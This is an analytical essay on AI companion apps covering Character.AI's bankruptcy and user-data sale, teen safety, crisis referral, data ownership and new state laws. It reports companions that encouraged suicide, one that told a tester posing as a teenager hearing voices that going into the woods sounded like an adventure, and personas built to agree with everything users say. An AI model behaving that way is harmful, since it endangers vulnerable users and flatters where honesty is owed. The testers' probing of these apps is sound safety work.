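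Users can also lose their companions when a company fails. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reported that the platform would close if no buyer would keep running it. The company found a buyer, and according to its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), existing users are to keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. A court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. State regulators were pushing back against the sale, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

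Megan Garcia came to believe that suddenly losing his chatbot had affected her son too. His parents had confiscated his phone a few days before he died, after he talked back to a teacher. She told Barron that she had not understood how much he would miss the chatbot, and that he had been "grieving someone in his mind". Nobody can confirm this, but it resembles what Replika's users described. If she is right, abruptly taking a companion away from an attached teenager is risky, even when the attachment is harmful.

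### Whether anyone under 18 should use one

Vasan is stricter than Maples about teenagers. She and Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, say nobody under 18 should use AI companions.

Researchers from Common Sense Media, with help from Vasan's laboratory, tested the apps by posing as teenagers on Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, another companion app. The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots* adds Snapchat to the list. The testers easily drew the chatbots into inappropriate conversations about sex, self-harm, violence, drugs and racial stereotypes. In one test, a researcher playing a teenage girl told her companion that she was hearing voices and thinking of going out into the middle of the woods. The companion replied that it sounded like an adventure.

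Nomi's founder replied that his app was not for people under 18 and that the company kept working to prevent misuse. Character.AI said it had added a protection against conversations about self-harm. Its terms had allowed Americans to use it from age 13.

These tests show how the apps respond when someone pushes them, but not how often real teenagers have such conversations or what happens to them afterwards. It is still reasonable to object to the apps on safety grounds without knowing either. If an adult posing as a girl who hears voices can get a companion to encourage her to wander into the woods, a girl who really hears voices may get the same answer without trying.

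Common Sense Media also criticised the Replika survey, wrongly saying that its subjects had used the app for only a month. A month was the minimum for taking part. A better objection is that Maples and colleagues surveyed only adults. Maples acknowledged this to Eagleman, though she added that some were only 18 or 19. Her results therefore can't show whether a companion is safe or useful for a fourteen-year-old.

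Vasan concedes anecdotal evidence of benefits for users in general, including relief from loneliness and depression. She wants more studies before deciding whether the apps are appropriate for children, because harm has already been documented. Maples did not propose an age limit in her published comments to Roose or in the Eagleman interview.

Vasan and Maples also worry about teenagers for different reasons. Vasan is concerned about age itself, because the parts of the brain that control impulses and regulate emotion are still developing and teenagers form intense attachments. They may also use a companion to avoid the awkward encounters that would help them learn to handle friendships. Maples told Roose that teenagers are at risk because they are often going through change. By her reasoning, a settled 16-year-old may be in less danger than a 45-year-old man whose marriage has just ended,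 and an age limit would not protect him.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would ban open-ended chats for users under 18. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, similarly argued in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that some adults are also susceptible to manipulation by these products. She said the ban left the company's incentives unchanged.

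A limit on companion apps would also not cover teenagers who confide in general-purpose assistants. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to his parents' lawsuit, he first used it for homework and later confided in it.

An age limit would also exclude a seventeen-year-old who has just started college and may be just as lonely as the eighteen-year-old in Maples's example. But nobody has shown that companions help people that young, and testers have shown how badly several popular ones can behave with them. For those apps, Vasan's limit is the more sensible policy. The limit would be harder to defend for a companion that had passed the same tests and then helped teenagers in a trial.

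## The design and oversight she asks for

Maples has made few outright demands. In her interview with Eagleman, she insisted that a companion that talks to users as an expert needs safeguards, and that companies must stop owning the data people give their companions. She only predicted that companions that push back would do well. She said building some difficulty into them would be "a nice idea", then explained why it might not work. She also complained that parents lacked oversight, but did not say who should provide it or how.

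### Sending people to a human expert

Maples said companies can either have a companion shut down a conversation about suicide or have it take part as an expert would, in which case it must make sure users know to talk to a human expert. She did not say which she prefers. But ending the conversation could leave a user with no one to talk to if it is four in the morning and nobody else is awake.

Replika took the second course in 2021 by referring users to crisis lines when certain keywords came up and by using scripts from psychologists. Maples and colleagues say the company included these measures "out of an abundance of caution", since therapy was not the app's main purpose.

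Automatic detection can miss real risks of self-harm and flag harmless messages. 404 Media found that Replika users had posted screenshots of companions encouraging suicide, and of companions treating unrelated messages as threats of self-harm. Character.AI later added a warning triggered by keywords, but when Roose tested the app for his 2024 column in The New York Times, he could still chat about depression and self-harm without setting it off.

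More ambitiously, Maples and colleagues propose combining language markers (wording that researchers have linked to suicidal thinking) with passive mobile sensing (data a phone collects in the background, such as the user's movements). They would build this research into popular companions because people already use them. A student who stopped leaving her room might then get help before she mentioned suicide.

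They are optimistic partly because some newer language models answered more than 83% of complex medical questions correctly. But answering medical questions is a different skill from recognizing that a teenager who writes about "coming home" means dying.

Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because few users are in immediate danger. Suppose an app has a million users, of whom 1,000 are close to suicide in a given week. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 900 people in danger and 49,950 who are not, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is right. That may be acceptable if the app responds with a kind message and a hotline number, but it would be much worse if the app called the police.

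Sensing also reduces privacy. The company would hold a record of when users leave the house as well as everything they have confessed. Maples and colleagues warn of "many unexplored risks" but do not discuss this one. They do cite research showing that people disclose suicidal thoughts more readily when the assessment is anonymous. If students learn that their companion is tracking them, some may stop confiding in it, leaving less text in which to detect the language markers.

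### Companions that push back

Eagleman raised a common criticism, that a companion which always tells users they are right can't teach them anything about relationships. Maples replied that companions which push back would "perform better" commercially, because people think an agent is more intelligent if it resists them. She said they would also be better for society, because she doesn't want people to treat abuse as normal. She said Replika already objects when a user is mean to it, for example by saying it is getting tired.

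That example is about insults, but Eagleman had asked about flattery. A companion that refuses to be sworn at can still agree that the user's roommate is to blame for every quarrel. Maples also gave no usage figures to support her commercial prediction, and companies have not obviously acted on it. UNC Media Hub's *The hidden dangers of AI therapy for teens* reports that Character.AI, Replika and Nomi still market tireless, non-judgmental confidants with personas designed to agree.

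Some of Maples's respondents said they took out their abusive tendencies on their Replika, and that this kept them from abusing people. She had not sought these reports, and they were among the things that surprised her most. She considers it an open question whether this behavior is harmful. She sees a strong argument that abusing a companion makes abuse seem normal, particularly if the companion never objects. On the other side, she compared it to pornography, which people feared would create a depraved society. In her view, pornography has made some kinds of sex more normal, but there is good evidence that it meets a basic need and has not upended society.

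The comparison provides little evidence about the people most at risk, because one user's girlfriend could be in more danger than before even if society as a whole is fine. The evidence that she is safer comes from the person who might hurt her, and he may be wrong about himself or lying. Researchers could also ask partners, or randomly assign users to companions that either tolerate abuse or refuse it.

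If the respondents are right, the companions Maples wants would take away their outlet. But self-reports are weak grounds for designing a product around abuse, so having companions refuse abuse seems the safer default until there is better evidence.

### Productive struggle

"Productive struggle" is Maples's term for the difficulty that helps people grow, in relationships and in learning. She told Eagleman that nothing can replace this hard work. A student who has to apologise to an angry friend learns something she won't learn from a companion that forgives her at once. But Maples thinks programming such difficulty into a companion would go against its basic function of being always available and accepting.

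She suggested that people might have several companions. One could be a teacher who provides structure and keeps the user in line, another a mentor or a "gently antagonistic" character, and another a motherly figure who accepts everything. She offered this as a picture of the future, not as a demand on companies.

Maples's own observations suggest that many people wouldn't choose a demanding companion, or at least wouldn't keep it for long. She said users create a companion, dislike it, perhaps because it is too snarky, and destroy it. She also pointed out how little people use Woebot and warned that it is hard to keep people to a narrow AI tutor when much richer companions are available. A student with a strict companion and an accepting one on the same phone can switch whenever the strict one becomes difficult, which she can't do with a roommate.

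Still, people pay for personal trainers and strict piano teachers, usually because they want a particular result. A demanding companion probably has the best chance with someone preparing for an exam or a hard conversation, or in a school that assigns it. It has a worse chance with a lonely person who opens an app at night for comfort, though that person may need the practice more.

The companions would also have to share data. Maples said that today's companions don't exchange information and have no common store of data, so a strict mentor would have no access to what the user had told the accepting friend. She expects this to change quickly, which would make it matter even more who holds the data.

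### Who owns the data

Maples has no companion because any data she gave it "would be owned by the company", and she said "that has to shift". Her alternative comes from *Pandora's Star*, a science fiction novel by Peter F. Hamilton in which people have personal software agents called e-butlers. As she described it, users keep all their data and the code comes to them. The agent still receives updates, but nobody has to put their mind and memories on the internet. She admitted that most users either assume the security is good or don't care.

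To build this today, a company would have to run the companion on the user's device or on a server the user controls. Small language models can run on a phone, but the strongest need far more computing power, so a private companion would probably be somewhat worse. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the data. Maples thinks "digital twins", agents that hold a user's data and personality, could be a trillion-dollar market.

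Her arrangement would make safety harder to check, because a company that can't read conversations can't easily find out whether its crisis referrals work. But the detector could also run on the phone, so the record of a user's movements would never have to leave the device.

Character.AI's bankruptcy has since made her worry concrete. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 42 attorneys general were fighting the company's plan to auction users' chats, including those of 2.1 million minors. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. The company's template sale contract contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

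The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* names the winning bidder as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which is to run the platform and receive adult users' information. If the court approves the sale, excluding the accounts of under-18s would deal with the most alarming part of the plan. But what adults confided in a chatbot two years ago would still pass to a company they had never heard of.

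Under Maples's arrangement, Character.AI would have had no chats to transfer. Users could still have lost their companions, because the company owns the AI models, which are part of the sale. A companion might not feel like the same friend if its memories were moved to another model.

### What parents can see

Maples's phrase "the Wild West" fairly described Character.AI when Roose quoted her in October 2024, because the app had no parental controls and no safety features specifically for under-18s. Citing the Setzer case, she told Eagleman in March 2025 that parents don't know their children have these relationships, and don't understand how smart the agents are or how attached a child can become.

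She has made no known detailed proposal for legislation. Her complaint could support anything from a leaflet for parents to full access to a child's chats, and these would have very different effects. A sixteen-year-old who knows that his mother can read every message may not tell the companion that he is thinking about suicide. But if she can't read the messages and he tells only the companion, she can't help him.

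Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026) describes California's SB 1119, which the governor signed in September 2026. The law requires companies to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Companies that admit children must turn off lasting memory of conversations by default. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* adds that only a parent can change some default settings. When a company judges that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

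Because companies can choose the crisis line, a parent may still never find out. This is a gap in oversight, but it means that teenagers who would say nothing if their parents were going to hear it can still speak. Most of these duties begin only in July 2027.

Character.AI went further than Maples had asked. Its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s took effect on 25 November 2025, and it said users whose age it could not confirm would have to verify it through an outside company, Persona. If the age checks work, the ban also benefits parents who have never heard of the app. But the ban did not remove minors' old conversations, which is why they were at issue in the auction a year later.

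### What the laws require for everyone else

California's earlier law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, comes closest to meeting Maples's demand for referral. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* bars companion chatbots from engaging with users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must publish the details and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention (Plural Policy, 2025). Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

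This turns what Replika did voluntarily in 2021 into a legal duty. But the referral depends on the user expressing suicidal thoughts, so it will help only if the software recognises indirect language.

SB 243 also requires a notice that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled. The notice prevents deception but probably does little about attachment. Most of Maples's respondents described Replika as software, and most also found it human-like.

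By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, nine of them due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require crisis protocols, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Oregon's law comes closest to Maples's hope of putting tested mental health research into popular apps. It requires companies to use clinical best practices and expertise to decide in advance what the chatbot does if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

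Other provisions fit badly with her views. Several states forbid chatbots to present themselves as mental health professionals, while Maples thinks the "true power" of companions is that a user can turn to a friend for expert help. A companion could perhaps give that help and still follow these laws by using clinical knowledge without claiming a licence. Connecticut is stricter about minors, and with narrow exceptions bars companies from offering them a companion that could foreseeably provide mental health services.

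Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* that China's government implemented rules in July 2026 meant to curb "emotional dependence" on chatbots. Maples has not asked for such rules, and her idea of a way station makes them difficult to get right. The respondent who outgrew her Replika had depended on it while she was suicidal. Cutting her off then could have harmed her, but intervening after a year of worsening isolation might help someone else.

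The American laws mostly sort users by age. Ten of the twelve state laws give minors extra protection, often including measures against emotional manipulation and dependence, but many of the depressed and chronically lonely people Maples worries about are adults. Adults generally get a notice that they are talking to software and a referral if they mention suicide. Tobey and colleagues' list of the laws' common principles includes neither user ownership of data nor a duty to build companions that disagree with their users, so a company may still sell adults a companion that agrees with everything they say and keep the transcripts.
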